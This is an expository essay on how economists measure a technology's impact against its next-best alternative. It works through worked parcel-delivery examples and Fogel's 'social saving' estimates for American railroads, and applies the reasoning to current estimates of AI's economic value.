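# How existing substitutes shrink the real-world impact of a transformative technology

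## What a technology can do and what it changes

The economic impact of a technology is the difference between the world with it and the world as it would have been without it. This difference is often smaller than the technology's fame suggests, because people without it would have used something else for the same purpose. The technology adds only what it does better than that substitute. Economic historians have worked with this idea since the 1960s, when Robert Fogel asked how much American railroads had added to what canals and wagons could already do. The idea now also matters for forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth.

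A technology can spread everywhere and still add little. Edgerton (2008), in *The Shock of the Old*, a history of technology in everyday use, gives the paper clip as an example. Offices everywhere have paper clips, but they also have staples, pins, folders and ring binders. People use the clip because it is slightly handier for many jobs, and that small advantage is enough to make it ubiquitous. The economist Hoyt Bleakley makes the same point about commercial rivalries in Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* (2013). When one product drives out another, we can infer that it had a cost advantage, but not how large that advantage was. VHS beat Betamax in the 1980s, and winning was profitable, but households could record television with a Betamax machine too.

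### A million people and two dollars

In an example from *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010), a survey of how economic historians value inventions, a million people buy something for $8 that used to cost $10. If each of them buys one parcel delivery a year, society is $2 million a year better off, because labour, fuel and vans worth that much are free for other uses. The $8 million that customers spend is not part of the gain, because the deliveries still cost that much.

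If the new method instead brings the price down only to $9.99, every customer may still switch to it, since nobody has a reason to pay the extra cent, but the gain is $10,000. Someone who only counted parcels would see complete adoption in both cases.

The $2 million figure is right only if the price fell because the cost fell. If the carriers merely gave up some profit, customers gained what the carriers lost, and society as a whole gained nothing.

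It also depends on the $10, which is harder to know. The $10 stands for the *next-best alternative*, which is what people would have used for the same purpose without the new technology, including any improvements made to it in the meantime. An account of what would have happened without the technology is called a *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so some historians have distrusted arguments that rely on one. Edgerton replies that anyone who calls a technology important already has a counterfactual in mind, usually an unstated one in which no alternative existed.

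Edgerton cites a newspaper article that imagined the world without computers and concluded that it would barely work. That fairly describes what would happen if every computer stopped this morning. But if electronic computers had never existed, offices would have carried on with punched-card machines, slide rules and teams of human calculators, presumably better ones than they had in 1945. For many uses these would have been poor replacements, and Edgerton grants that for some there may be no replacement at all. The parcel example shows the same difference between losing a technology and never having had it. If the new carriers closed overnight, the damage would exceed $2 a parcel for a while, because the old carriers have sold the vans they would still have if the new carriers had never opened.

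### What makes the gain smaller

Good substitutes reduce the gain most directly. Suppose that without the new method, the old carriers would have bought better vans and cut their price from $10 to $9. The new method, at $8, then saves $1 a parcel, or $1 million in all, even though a million people still use it and pay $8 million for it. Comparing it with the old price of $10 would also count savings that customers would have had anyway. The gain is larger when the alternative is bad. Compared with a messenger on foot who charges $30, the new method saves up to $22 a parcel, though many people would not have sent a parcel at that price.

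A new method may also need things that nobody has built yet. Economists use the term *complementary investment* for spending on the other equipment, skills, organisation or infrastructure without which a technology yields little. If the $8 price depends on local sorting depots, and only a quarter of the customers live near one, the other 750,000 keep paying $10 and the gain is $500,000 a year until someone builds more depots. If a full set of depots adds $1.2 million a year to the carriers' costs, on top of the $8 million, the gain at full coverage is $800,000 a year.

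The technology's impact also depends on how much of the job it leaves unchanged. If $4 of the original $10 pays for driving and $6 pays the people who sort the parcels and carry them to the door, the new method saves $2 by halving the cost of driving. A far better method that made driving free would save another $2, bringing the price to $6, and no further savings from driving would be possible. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the term *weak links* for tasks that hold back the whole in this way. Jones observes that computers invert matrices (large tables of numbers) very quickly, but a human still has to decide which matrix to invert. Rules can have a similar effect. If the law permits the new method on only half the routes, half the parcels save $2 each and the gain is $1 million.

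These reductions compound. If the old carriers would have reached $9 and the law opens half the routes, the gain is $500,000, a quarter of the first estimate, even though the new method is as good as before.

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, according to economist Timothy Taylor's commentary on Jones's work, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026). If AI made all software free, total output would rise by a limited amount, because most of what people buy isn't software. Taylor also quotes Jones's point that a desktop computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, much as it had since 1870.

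Computers may have contributed to growth even though the rate held steady at 2%, because growth might have slowed without them. Taylor allows that a long run of great inventions may have been necessary just to keep the rate where it was. The growth rate before computers may therefore differ from what the rate would have been after 1970 without them.

### Income, productivity and what buyers would have paid

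The significance of a $2 million gain depends on the size of the economy, so economists usually express such gains as a share of national income. *National income* is what people and firms earn from production, such as wages, profits and rents, minus the wear on buildings and machines, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis explains in *National income (NI)*. A related measure, gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of the final goods and services a country produces, as the bureau defines it in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. In a tiny country with a national income of $200 million, the parcel saving equals 1% of national income.

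*Productivity* is output per unit of input, so it depends on which inputs are counted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, compares firms that dig trenches. One employs ten people who dig a mile a day by hand. Another digs a mile a day with two people and an excavator, so its output per hour of work, or labour productivity, is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight workers, so the two firms have the same *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. A third firm, also with two workers and an excavator, digs a mile and a half a day. Its TFP is higher, perhaps because it trains or schedules its workers better.

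The excavator in the second firm is an extreme case of a technology with a good substitute. It does the work of eight people but leaves society no richer, because eight people could do that work for the same money. The parcel carriers, by contrast, now deliver the same million parcels with $8 million of resources instead of $10 million, which raises TFP in parcel delivery by a quarter. This raises the tiny country's overall TFP by the same 1% as before, because parcels are a small part of what it produces.

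Income and output figures leave out some of what people gain. A customer who would have paid up to $15 for a delivery, but pays $8, gains $7 of *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price. The new method added only $2 of this, because the customer already had a surplus of $5 at the old price of $10. Another customer, who would have paid at most $9, sent nothing at the old price and gains only $1 at $8. If many of the million are like that, the $2 million figure is too high.

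Some gains do not pass through any market. Leunig gives the example of a leisure traveller who saves an hour by taking a faster train. The traveller values that hour, but measured national income need not change.

### Use, spending and gain

The impact of a new technology is how much worse off everyone would be without it. People often confuse this with how many people use it or how much money goes into it. In the parcel example, the technology has a million customers and $8 million goes into it, but everyone together would be $2 million worse off without it.

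For chatbots such as ChatGPT, the answers differ even more, and their order changes. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) put the number of US adults who use such tools at 115 million. They cite an estimate that the main sellers took $14.2 billion in revenue from consumers worldwide in 2025. In March 2026, they surveyed about 1,900 users. Each respondent said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Over a year and across all users, that makes a consumer surplus of about $172 billion, many times the revenue. Most users pay nothing, so spending greatly understates the gain.

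Most of the estimated $172 billion surplus belongs to a minority of users who value the tools highly. The median user wanted only $11.40 a month to give up the tools, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be about $16 billion. The estimate also relies on answers to a hypothetical question from people who take online surveys. But the average may be too low, because 12% of respondents turned down even $500, the highest sum offered. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the estimate. The increase since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

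In principle, respondents' answers already allow for substitutes, since someone without a chatbot can still use a search engine or ask a colleague. But the question removes every AI tool at once, for one month, from people who have grown used to them. That is close to Edgerton's world in which the computers stop this morning, and very different from asking what any single product adds. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and people who used several tools did not value them significantly more than people who used one. The researchers suggest this may mean that one tool can largely replace another. If so, losing any one of them would matter far less to its users than losing them all.

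A count of users also doesn't show how much each person uses the technology. Respondents said AI supports around 20% of their work on average, with a median of 10%. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, that companies are adopting AI rapidly, although most use it lightly or not at all. They judge its effect on productivity across the economy to be small so far.

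Spending is the easiest of the three to mistake for impact, because the sums are so large. The construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI, is set to be among the largest peacetime investment expansions in American history. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate the United States without this construction, and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the money buys imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the effect was about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is one model and that it covers only the demand created by the boom. The estimate doesn't measure how useful the AI is, since it excludes any effect on productivity, the signs of which Furman calls "debatable and not large" so far.

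### Gains that the simple sum leaves out

The $2 million includes only the savings of people who send parcels, and serious critics think this can miss most of the effect. Cheaper delivery may let a workshop sell to the whole country, grow into a factory and make its goods for less. It may also let firms settle near one another and share suppliers and skilled workers. Leunig lists both objections and adds that the method does not cover structural changes in an economy, such as the movement from farming to industry.

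Richard Hornbeck, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that railroads can bring gains well beyond the savings on freight, according to Northwestern Engineering's *During Moses Lecture, Hornbeck Challenges Traditional Estimates of Transportation Infrastructure Value* (2025). Counting only those savings assumes that the economy already puts its labour and machines to their best use. Real economies do not, so there is more to gain when a railroad helps productive firms expand. A Becker Friedman Institute research brief on Hornbeck's work concludes that railroads contributed substantially to American growth once such indirect benefits are counted. The Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) reports that two of the bank's economists had also argued that the contribution may be much greater than Fogel thought.

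The simple sum is therefore too high when many customers would have done without at the old price, and too low when cheaper delivery changes what other firms can do. Which error is larger varies by technology. Railroads are the best case for comparing the two because they are the only technology that economic historians have studied extensively in this way.

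## How to value a technology against its next-best alternative

The measure that economic historians have applied to railroads is the *social saving*. It is the extra cost of doing everything people now do with a technology by the next-best alternative instead:

social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity used now

For the parcel carriers, the saving is ($10 − $8) × 1 million, or $2 million a year. For railroads, *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (Fogel 1979) defines it as the difference between the actual cost of shipping goods in a given year and what shipping the same goods between the same points would have cost without railroads.

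Historians seldom know what a service cost to provide, so they use prices in the formula instead. This works if competition keeps prices close to costs. Suppose the old carriers charge $10 a parcel, which is also their cost, while the new carriers charge $8 but spend only $7. Society gains $3 a parcel, but a calculation from prices shows only $2 because it misses the $1 that the new carriers keep as extra profit.

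Ford's Model T is an unusually easy case because the price of its next-best alternative, a car made without a production line, is on record. Ford cut the car's price from $960 in 1909 to $360 in 1916, after introducing the production line. In 1916 dollars, the price fell by $786. Ford sold 577,036 of the cars in 1916, so Leunig calculates a social saving of $453 million, about 1% of US GDP. The earlier price is available because Ford did not invent the car, as Leunig and Voth (2011) point out in *Spinning Welfare*. Leunig also sees no reason to think that the 1909 cost would have changed much by 1916 without the production line.

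### Buyers who would not have paid the old price

The Model T figure assumes that Americans would have bought all 577,036 cars at more than three times the price, but many buyers surely would not have. Economists measure how buyers respond to price by the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. The social saving formula treats this elasticity as zero.

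A price elasticity of zero is about right for a few things. Leunig's examples include smog tests in California, where hardly anyone has a car tested more often than the law requires. But most people buy less of something when it costs more, and then the formula overstates what they gain. Suppose customers send 600,000 parcels when delivery costs $10 and a million when it costs $8. The price cut saves $2 on each of the first 600,000. The senders of the other 400,000 value delivery at between $8 and $10, so if their valuations are spread evenly, they gain an average of $1 per parcel. Consumer surplus rises by $1.6 million, but the social saving is $2 million because it counts the full $2 on every parcel.

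The gap widens quickly when prices fall a long way. Leunig works it out for a constant elasticity, meaning that buyers respond by the same percentage at every price level:

rise in consumer surplus ÷ social saving = (R^(e+1) − 1) ÷ [(e + 1) × (R − 1)]

Here R is the old price divided by the new one, and e is the elasticity, a negative number. At an elasticity of −1, people spend the same total on the good whatever it costs, so they buy twice as much when the price halves. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, but as e approaches −1 the ratio approaches ln R ÷ (R − 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. This produces the following shares:

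| Old price compared with new | Rise in consumer surplus as a share of the social saving |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 69% |
| 4 to 1 | 46% |
| 5 to 1 | 40% |
| 10 to 1 | 26% |

For a 10% price cut, the share is 95%, so the choice of measure hardly matters. The share is lower when demand responds more strongly to price. If the price falls by three-quarters, the share is 25% at an elasticity of −2, instead of 46%. For the Model T, an elasticity of −1 would reduce the gain from $453 million to about $240 million, or roughly half a percent of GDP.

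Leunig also applies the formula to British rail passengers in 1865, using the historian James Foreman-Peck's figures. Stagecoach travel had cost at least eight times as much as rail, and the elasticity was about −1.3, which makes the social saving 4.5 times the consumer surplus. With Foreman-Peck's alternative assumptions, a 12-to-1 price fall and an elasticity of −1.5, it is 7.7 times as large. The two measures are closest for a modest improvement to something that many people already buy, and differ most for the inventions people most want to value, dramatic ones that create most of their own demand.

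The correction depends on the price gap as well as the elasticity. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, puts the elasticity for rail freight at around −0.5 and suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the usual freight estimates are about twice as high as they should be. Under the formula above, this holds only where the alternative cost about nine times as much as rail. Where it cost twice as much, the estimates are about 20% too high.

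Leunig explains that Fogel used a measure that overstates the gains because he wanted to show that railroads were not indispensable, and a small number is more convincing if the method exaggerates it. The measure can also leave out indirect gains, such as those that Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimate for railroads in *Growth Off the Rails*. A practical reason to use it is that old business records contain prices and quantities, but never elasticities. Still, anyone who wants to know how much users gained, and can make a reasonable guess at the elasticity, should probably calculate the consumer surplus.

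### Productivity and growth accounting

A social saving is a saving of resources, so it also appears as a rise in TFP. Crafts shows how the two fit together:

social saving as a share of GDP = percentage rise in the industry's TFP × the industry's revenue as a share of GDP

The parcel carriers' revenue is 4% of the tiny country's national income, so the 25% rise in their total factor productivity gives the same 1% as before (4% × 25%). The equation holds because, with competition and unchanged wages and profit rates, the price of delivering a parcel can fall only if each delivery uses fewer inputs.

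*Growth accounting* usually gives a larger answer. It divides measured economic growth into the contributions of labour, different types of capital and TFP, and it credits a new technology with both the rise in TFP and the capital invested in the technology. Suppose the new carriers put $3 million into vans and sorting machines, which earn an ordinary return of $300,000 a year. Growth accounting would add that $300,000 to the $2 million, for a total contribution of $2.3 million, or 1.15% of national income.

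Without the new method, though, investors would have put the $3 million into something else, perhaps bakeries, and earned about $300,000 there, so the social saving leaves this return out. Crafts says the two methods answer different questions. Growth accounting measures how much a technology contributed to growth, without considering what the same resources would have produced elsewhere. The social saving estimates how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Leunig says more bluntly that growth accounting implicitly assumes the resources would otherwise have stood idle.

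The difference is large for computers and telecommunications. Crafts cites a growth accounting study that credited them with 1.29 percentage points of annual US growth in 1995–2000, of which 0.86 came from investment in the equipment and 0.43 from TFP. Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that users gained 0.59 points a year in 1992–99. The periods don't match, and Leunig notes that what they called a social saving was really consumer surplus. Even so, 1.29 points is probably far too high an estimate of the growth that America would have lost without computers.

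International trade can separate the two measures further. By growth accounting, the same technologies added 3.82 percentage points to Ireland's annual growth, while Bayoumi and Haacker's estimate was 0.39 points. Ireland produced information technology worth 14% of its GDP but spent only 1.4% of GDP on it. Prices were falling fast, so much of the benefit went to foreign customers. Similarly, Britain exported about half of the cotton goods it made in the industrial revolution, and they became much cheaper compared with other goods. Crafts cites the historian Knick Harley's estimate that Britain gained a little over 11% of its 1841 income from the industry's growth. The figure would have been 25% without allowing for the falling price of British exports.

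### When the old and the new compete side by side

The economic historian Stanley Lebergott used the logic of the formula to challenge low estimates of what railroads were worth. Suppose that railroads and canals offer exactly the same service and that shippers continue to use both. Then neither can be cheaper, because shippers would all have moved to the cheaper one. The formula multiplies the cost difference, which is zero, by the amount of freight, so the social saving of a railroad that competes with a surviving canal must also be zero.

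Weiss, in a comment also titled *United States Transport Advance and Externalities*, recalls that Lebergott dismissed the low estimates of the railroads' importance as "startling but uninteresting" and proposed another way to measure it. The argument is logically sound, but it requires rail and water transport to be perfect substitutes, which Leunig considers "an assumption too far". Fogel's critics disagreed about this too. Several, including Lebergott, complained that he had failed to see that rail and water transport were the same product, while the economist Meghnad Desai thought he had wrongly treated them as perfect substitutes.

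Footnotes in Lebergott's *United States Transport Advance and Externalities* (1966) suggest that canal transport and faster, more reliable transport were different products. One cites an 1837 report that ice closed Pennsylvania's canals for an average of 112 days. Another cites an 1831 source saying that merchants often sent cotton by road, at much higher rates than the canals charged, because they cared so much about speed and certainty of delivery.

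When two services differ, both can survive even though one of them benefits many people. Suppose the old carriers charge $7 and take four days, while the new ones charge $8 and take one. Customers who value the three days saved at less than $1 stay with the old carriers. A customer who values them at exactly $1 is indifferent and gains nothing from the new service. But a pharmacist who would pay $6 extra for speed gains $5 on every parcel. That both services survive shows only that some customer is close to indifferent between them. Yet applying the formula to the two prices gives a loss to society of $1 for every parcel the new carriers deliver.

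### Why switching at equal cost adds nothing

Replacing workers with machines can also bring no immediate gain. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it as cheaply as a worker. If the machine's cost has been falling gradually, the firm switches when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. Jones and Tonetti (2026) prove this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using a model of an economy where either workers or machines can perform each task. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves faster than the worker.

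Suppose a parcel-sorting machine first matches the cost of sorting by hand when both cost $100 a batch. Each year after that, sorting by hand gets $2 cheaper as workers get better at it, and sorting by machine gets $10 cheaper.

| Years after the switch | Cost by hand | Cost by machine | Saving per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 1 | $98 | $90 | $8 |
| 2 | $96 | $80 | $16 |
| 3 | $94 | $70 | $24 |
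| 4 | $92 | $60 | $32 |
| 5 | $90 | $50 | $40 |

A firm that sorts 1,000 batches a year saves nothing in the year of the switch and $40,000 in the fifth year after it. Comparing its fifth-year costs with its costs before the switch would put the saving at $50,000, but the firm would have saved $10,000 of that anyway, because its workers would have become better at sorting.

Jones and Tonetti make the same point about the whole economy. Their equation splits TFP growth into two parts. The first is the improvement that would happen without faster-improving machines, such as people getting better at their work. The second is the machines' share of costs multiplied by how much faster machines improve than people. If machines account for 35% of costs and improve 3 percentage points a year faster, they add about one point a year to TFP growth. The equation has no term for switching to machines,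 but switching affects later growth because more of the work is then done by machines, which improve faster.

Whether automation caused the $40 saving depends on how "automation" is defined. It contributed nothing if the word means only the switch from worker to machine, and the full $40 if it also includes the cost advantage the machine has gained over the worker since then. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new firms. Apple and Google added little in their first year and a great deal later, so the answer depends on how long they count as new.

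The initial saving is zero only when costs change smoothly. If someone invents a machine that sorts a batch for $70 when workers cost $100, firms that adopt it immediately save $30 a batch. A legal ban can have the same effect. If the law had banned the machine in the example for its first three years, firms would have saved $24 a batch on the day the ban ended, because the machine would have kept improving during the ban.

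This also helps with Lebergott's puzzle. Some tasks are harder for machines than others, so at any moment there is likely to be a task that some firms do by hand and others by machine at the same cost, because machines have only just caught up. Machines save nothing on that task, but they do save money on other tasks, where they became cheaper than hand labor years ago.

### When the alternative's price is misleading

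The old unit cost in the formula should be what the alternative would cost today, at today's volume, if the new technology had never existed. Historians can observe only what the alternative cost before the technology arrived, or its price now that the two compete. Either figure can be too high or too low.

Comparing a new technology with the surviving version of its alternative overstates the new technology's value if people would otherwise have gone on improving the alternative. Inventors and investors lose interest in a method that is being replaced, so the surviving version may be much worse than the one that would have existed. Leunig notes that historians therefore have the difficult job of estimating the costs of an obsolete technology long after anyone stopped trying to improve it.

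A social saving estimate is too low if the alternative can handle only part of the traffic cheaply. Longinotti (2012), in *Going Beyond Social Savings*, examines this using the case of Brunner Mond, a British chemical company that needed over a million tons of coal, limestone and other materials a year by 1914. In the early 1900s, after a labour dispute at its usual quarries, the company investigated other suppliers and compared the cost of rail and water transport for three deliveries. The prices were close, and rail was slightly more expensive in two of the three cases. A social saving calculated from these prices would be close to zero or negative.

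Longinotti argues that prices in a market with only canals cannot be inferred from prices in a market with both railways and canals. In 1905 British railways carried 460 million tons of goods and the waterways 40 million. Without railways, the waterways would have had to carry more than ten times their traffic, which they could not have done at the same price. About 40% of the network was too narrow for large loads, and a shortage of water would have made it hard to build many bigger canals. In Longinotti's account, industry would still have grown without railways, but mostly on the coast.

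Suppose the old parcel carriers can deliver the first parcel for $7, but the cost of one more parcel rises by $1 for every 100,000 they deliver, because they have to use worse routes and more crowded depots. If the new carriers charge $8, the old ones deliver only 100,000 parcels. Both charge $8, so the formula gives a saving of zero. Without the new carriers, the old ones would also deliver the other 900,000 parcels, and the cost of each additional parcel would climb from $8 to $17. That averages $4.50 more per parcel than the new carriers charge, or $4.05 million in all. Fewer people would send parcels at those prices, so the true loss would be smaller, but still more than zero. Lebergott's result therefore fails even for perfect substitutes if the old service costs more per parcel as it expands.

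Fogel replied that this objection confuses the short run with the long run. Given time, engineers could have enlarged locks, channels and boats to handle the traffic, and bigger boats might even have made each ton cheaper to carry. This is a fair point, but it is weaker where there isn't enough land or water for bigger canals.

Competition from the new technology can also make the old one cheaper. American dock workers at key transfer points, such as New Orleans and New York, earned two to three times as much per hour as other freight handlers, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The bank's economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz found that railroads weakened the dockers' bargaining power by giving shippers another route. Some New Orleans unions changed their rules between 1885 and 1905 so that work went 20% faster. The price of water transport in 1890 therefore already reflected some of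 the railroads' effect. Not all of that price reduction counts as a social saving, however, because lower dock wages only transfer money from dockers to shippers, whereas faster loading saves labour.

### Better service and new goods

The formula treats a new technology as a cheaper way to get the same thing, but people often choose a technology because it gives them something better. Crafts points out that rail passengers in many countries paid more than they would have for the older way of travelling because they wanted the speed. Judged by fares alone, railways would seem to have made these passengers worse off. Historians correct for this by valuing the time saved and adding it to the cost of the slower journey. This works fairly well for time, because wages give some idea of what an hour is worth, but comfort and reliability are harder to price.

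Cinema shows how much a difference in quality can matter. Leunig reports estimates by the historian Gerben Bakker, who valued cinema in 1938 against live entertainment. The social saving was 2.3% of GDP in the United States, 1.37% in France and 0.32% in Britain. Live shows were much cheaper in Britain, so films saved audiences less. The French figure is lower than the American one because people watched fewer films. The price of films relative to live shows was about the same in both countries, but most films were in English, so French audiences kept going to live shows, which were in French. The formula does not measure how much less a French audience got from each film it did watch.

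Some new goods, such as voicemail, had no worse version on sale before them, so an economist has no old unit cost to put into the formula. One solution is to estimate the price at which the last customer would give up the new good, and to measure the consumer surplus between that price and the actual one. Crafts cites a shortcut from the economist Jerry Hausman, which estimates the gain as roughly half of the seller's revenue divided by the size of the price elasticity. Hausman used such methods to value voice messaging in the United States at $1.27 billion a year.

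The shortcut is exact if the demand curve is a straight line. If a new service earns $8 from each of a million customers and its elasticity is −2, the gain is $2 million, because demand would reach zero at $12 and the average customer has a surplus of $2. If the elasticity is −4, the gain is only $1 million. Customers with good alternatives leave quickly when the price rises, so the elasticity reflects the substitutes even when the economist cannot name them. The method's weakness is that it relies on how many people would buy at prices far above any that a seller has charged.

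## American railroads compared with canals and wagons

Before the 1960s, many historians believed that the American economy could not have grown as it did without railroads. The economist Walt Rostow, for example, thought they were decisive in starting the country's sustained growth. By 1890 railroads ran almost everywhere and carried most of the freight. Fogel replied that they would have spread just as widely if they had been only a little cheaper than boats. He set out to measure how much cheaper they were.

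### Farm freight in 1890

Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, began with long-distance trade in wheat, corn, pork and beef. Merchants collected these goods in nine Midwestern markets and shipped them to about 90 trading centres in the East and South. Boats could have carried them by lake, river and canal. In his 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Fogel's final estimate was that sending everything by water would have cost at most $73 million more a year, or 0.6% of gross national product, according to Donaldson and Hornbeck's (2013) working paper of the same title.

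Railroads made more difference to the first part of the journey, from the farm to the Midwestern market, because they spared farmers long trips by wagon. Fogel assumed that without railroads, farmers more than 40 miles from navigable water would have given up their land. The loss on that land could not exceed the rent it earned, about $154 million a year. Farmers closer to water would have paid at most $94 million more for transport. These two losses add up to $248 million, or 2.1% of GNP. Including the rest of the journey brings the total for farm freight to $321 million, or 2.7%.

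Americans without railroads would probably have dug more canals. Fogel studied detailed terrain maps and proposed 37 new canals totaling 5,000 miles. They would have brought most of the abandoned land, by value, within 40 miles of water and removed 30% of the loss on local freight. After adjustments of this kind, Fogel's estimate for all farm freight was 1.78% of GNP, according to *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*.

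Fogel then extended the calculation to coal, timber and all other freight, "rather crudely" in Leunig's view, and found a social saving of at most 4.7% of GNP. This figure excludes passengers, and its method differs from that of the 2.7% figure because it counts the full extra cost of every shipment, including crops from land that nobody would have farmed without a railroad.

| What the estimate covers | Alternative to railroads | Social saving in 1890 |
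|---|---|---|
| Long-distance farm freight | Existing waterways | 0.6% of GNP |
| Local farm freight | Existing waterways and wagons | 2.1% of GNP |
| All farm freight | Existing waterways and wagons | 2.7% of GNP |
| All freight | Waterways and wagons | 4.7% of GNP |
| Railroad freight | Wagons only | Over a third of national income |

### One ton of grain

Suppose a farmer wants to send a ton of grain to a city 1,000 miles away, and the farm is 10 miles from a railroad and 30 miles from a waterway. At Fogel's average rates, moving a ton one mile costs 23.1 cents by wagon, 0.63 cents by train and 0.49 cents by boat. Loading a ton onto a train or boat costs another 50 cents, and unloading it costs 50 cents more.

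| | By railroad | By water |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon from the farm | $2.31 | $6.93 |
| Loading and unloading | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1,000 miles by train or boat | $6.30 | $4.90 |
| Total | $9.61 | $12.83 |

The railroad saves the farmer $3.22. The shorter wagon trip saves $4.62, but the train, which costs more per mile than the boat, adds back $1.40. If the waterway were less than 16 miles from the farm, the boat would be cheaper. Ten miles by wagon costs as much as about 370 miles by train or 470 by boat, so the length of the wagon trip matters most.

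Water routes are rarely direct, however, and in Fogel's sample of long-distance routes they were on average 70% longer than rail routes. If the boat has to travel 1,700 miles to match a 1,000-mile rail trip, the water route costs $16.26 and the railroad saves $6.65. The shorter wagon trip still accounts for about 70% of that saving.

Leunig reports that 85% of Fogel's social saving, before allowing for abandoned land, came from replacing wagons. In a separate estimate, the economic historian Albert Fishlow found that the main trunk lines contributed only 8% of the total. These were among the busiest railroads in the country, but they tended to follow routes that already had good canals. The most valuable lines replaced long wagon trips.

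The estimate with only wagons is so large, at more than a third of national income, because it counts the cost of hauling freight that Americans would mostly not have sent by wagon. Hauling the grain all the way by wagon would cost $231, about six times the value of an average ton of freight, and no farmer would have paid that. Americans' actual loss would therefore have been smaller than the estimate.

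### Slow boats and frozen canals

Boats were slower than trains, and ice closed the northern waterways in winter, so Fogel added these costs to the water rate. The resulting 0.49 cents per mile includes 0.194 cents for delay and winter storage, 0.025 for insurance against lost cargo and 0.073 for public spending on waterways. The boat charge was about 0.2 cents, less than a third of the railroad rate. For the ton of grain, the allowance for delay and winter storage comes to $1.94.

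Most of these adjustments probably favour the railroads. Fogel assumed that boats took a month longer than trains, although the average difference was probably less than a week. Express freight trains between New York and Chicago averaged 12 miles an hour, and boats on the Great Lakes averaged more than 9. For the winter, Fogel considered the cost of keeping an extra six months' stock in the East. Storing grain would have cost only about $5 million a year for the whole trade. Cold storage for meat would have cost about $25 million, but merchants could have avoided much of that by sending live animals east and feeding them there.

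An average charge for delay suits wheat better than goods that spoil or go out of fashion. Fogel's allowance for delay covers farm goods, and extending the results to all other freight assumes that its owners cared about speed about as much as owners of farm goods did.

### How firm the estimate is

Fishlow put the social saving for 1890 at about twice Fogel's figure, a difference of around $600 million. Leunig considers both men careful researchers who made defensible choices about incomplete data, but concludes that nobody should treat either figure as authoritative. The estimates depend heavily on what non-rail transport would have cost in a country without railroads, and there are no records of those costs.

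Other objections would raise Fogel's estimates only slightly. Some critics said that rivers on his map were too shallow for the extra traffic. Fogel answered that digging canals alongside 5,000 miles of river would raise the social saving by 0.1% of GNP, and that doubling the cost of the 37 new canals would add about the same. If railroads charged more than their costs, the estimate for farm freight might rise from 1.78% to 1.93%. Estimates fall when they allow for customers who would have shipped less at higher prices. With a price elasticity of −1, Fogel's farm estimate falls by 28% and Fishlow's freight estimate by 48%.

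Donaldson and Hornbeck checked the 40-mile limit with digital maps and county records that Fogel did not have. Land more than 40 miles from both water and railroads earned only $4 million in 1890, so the limit seems reasonable. They also tried replacing the limit with the assumption that land loses value steadily with each mile from a railroad or waterway. The loss on local freight then rises from 2.1% to 2.7% of GNP, and the new canals recover 31% of it, almost exactly the share Fogel had found.

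By their figures, all the farmland in the United States earned about $642 million a year, or 5.35% of GNP, so a calculation based on land rents could not show a larger loss even if every acre had become worthless. Fogel's 2.7% is half of that, which is a modest share of the economy but would have been a severe blow to farming.

### Railways in other countries

If Fogel's reasoning is right, railroads should have been worth more in countries with poor waterways. Leunig collected estimates from many countries and recalculated them where necessary so that all treat demand as fixed. Some of the estimates seem to fit this prediction very well.

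| Country | Year | Social saving, share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Britain (freight) | 1865 | 4.1% |
| Spain | 1878 | 7.5% |
| Spain | 1912 | 11% |
| Mexico and Brazil | 1910 and 1913 | About 20–40% |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.6% |
| Colombia | 1924 | 4.8% |
| China | 1933 | 0.5% |

Britain already had many canals when it built its railways, while Mexico and Brazil had few. The estimates for Mexico and Brazil are close to what Fogel found for the United States with wagons as the only alternative. But the figures for Russia and Colombia are only slightly above Britain's, and China's is far below it, although the same reasoning would lead us to expect high figures for all three.

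One possible reason is that these countries built few railways or used them little. A railway that saves $10 a ton on a million tons has the same social saving as one that saves $2 a ton on five million, so even a country with terrible roads can have a low social saving if its railways carry little freight. Leunig also suggests other explanations, such as good rivers and coastal shipping, flat land that made wagons cheaper, badly run railways, or laws that discouraged trade. Reporting the saving per mile of track, or per ton carried one mile, would help distinguish these explanations.

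The comparison is also weak evidence because the estimates come from different researchers, none of whom studied more than one country, and cover dates from 1846 to 1933. Spain's figure rose by almost half in 34 years. One of the two estimates for Brazil is half the other, although the same historian made both. The contrast between Britain and Latin America is probably too large for such differences to explain, but a gap of a few percentage points between two countries means little.

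### Larger markets and larger factories

The economic historian Paul David argued in 1969 that Fogel had left out the gains from larger factories, which may make goods for less once cheap transport lets them sell to more people. David suggested that this could make the benefits ten times as large as the social saving, but he named no industries where it had happened.

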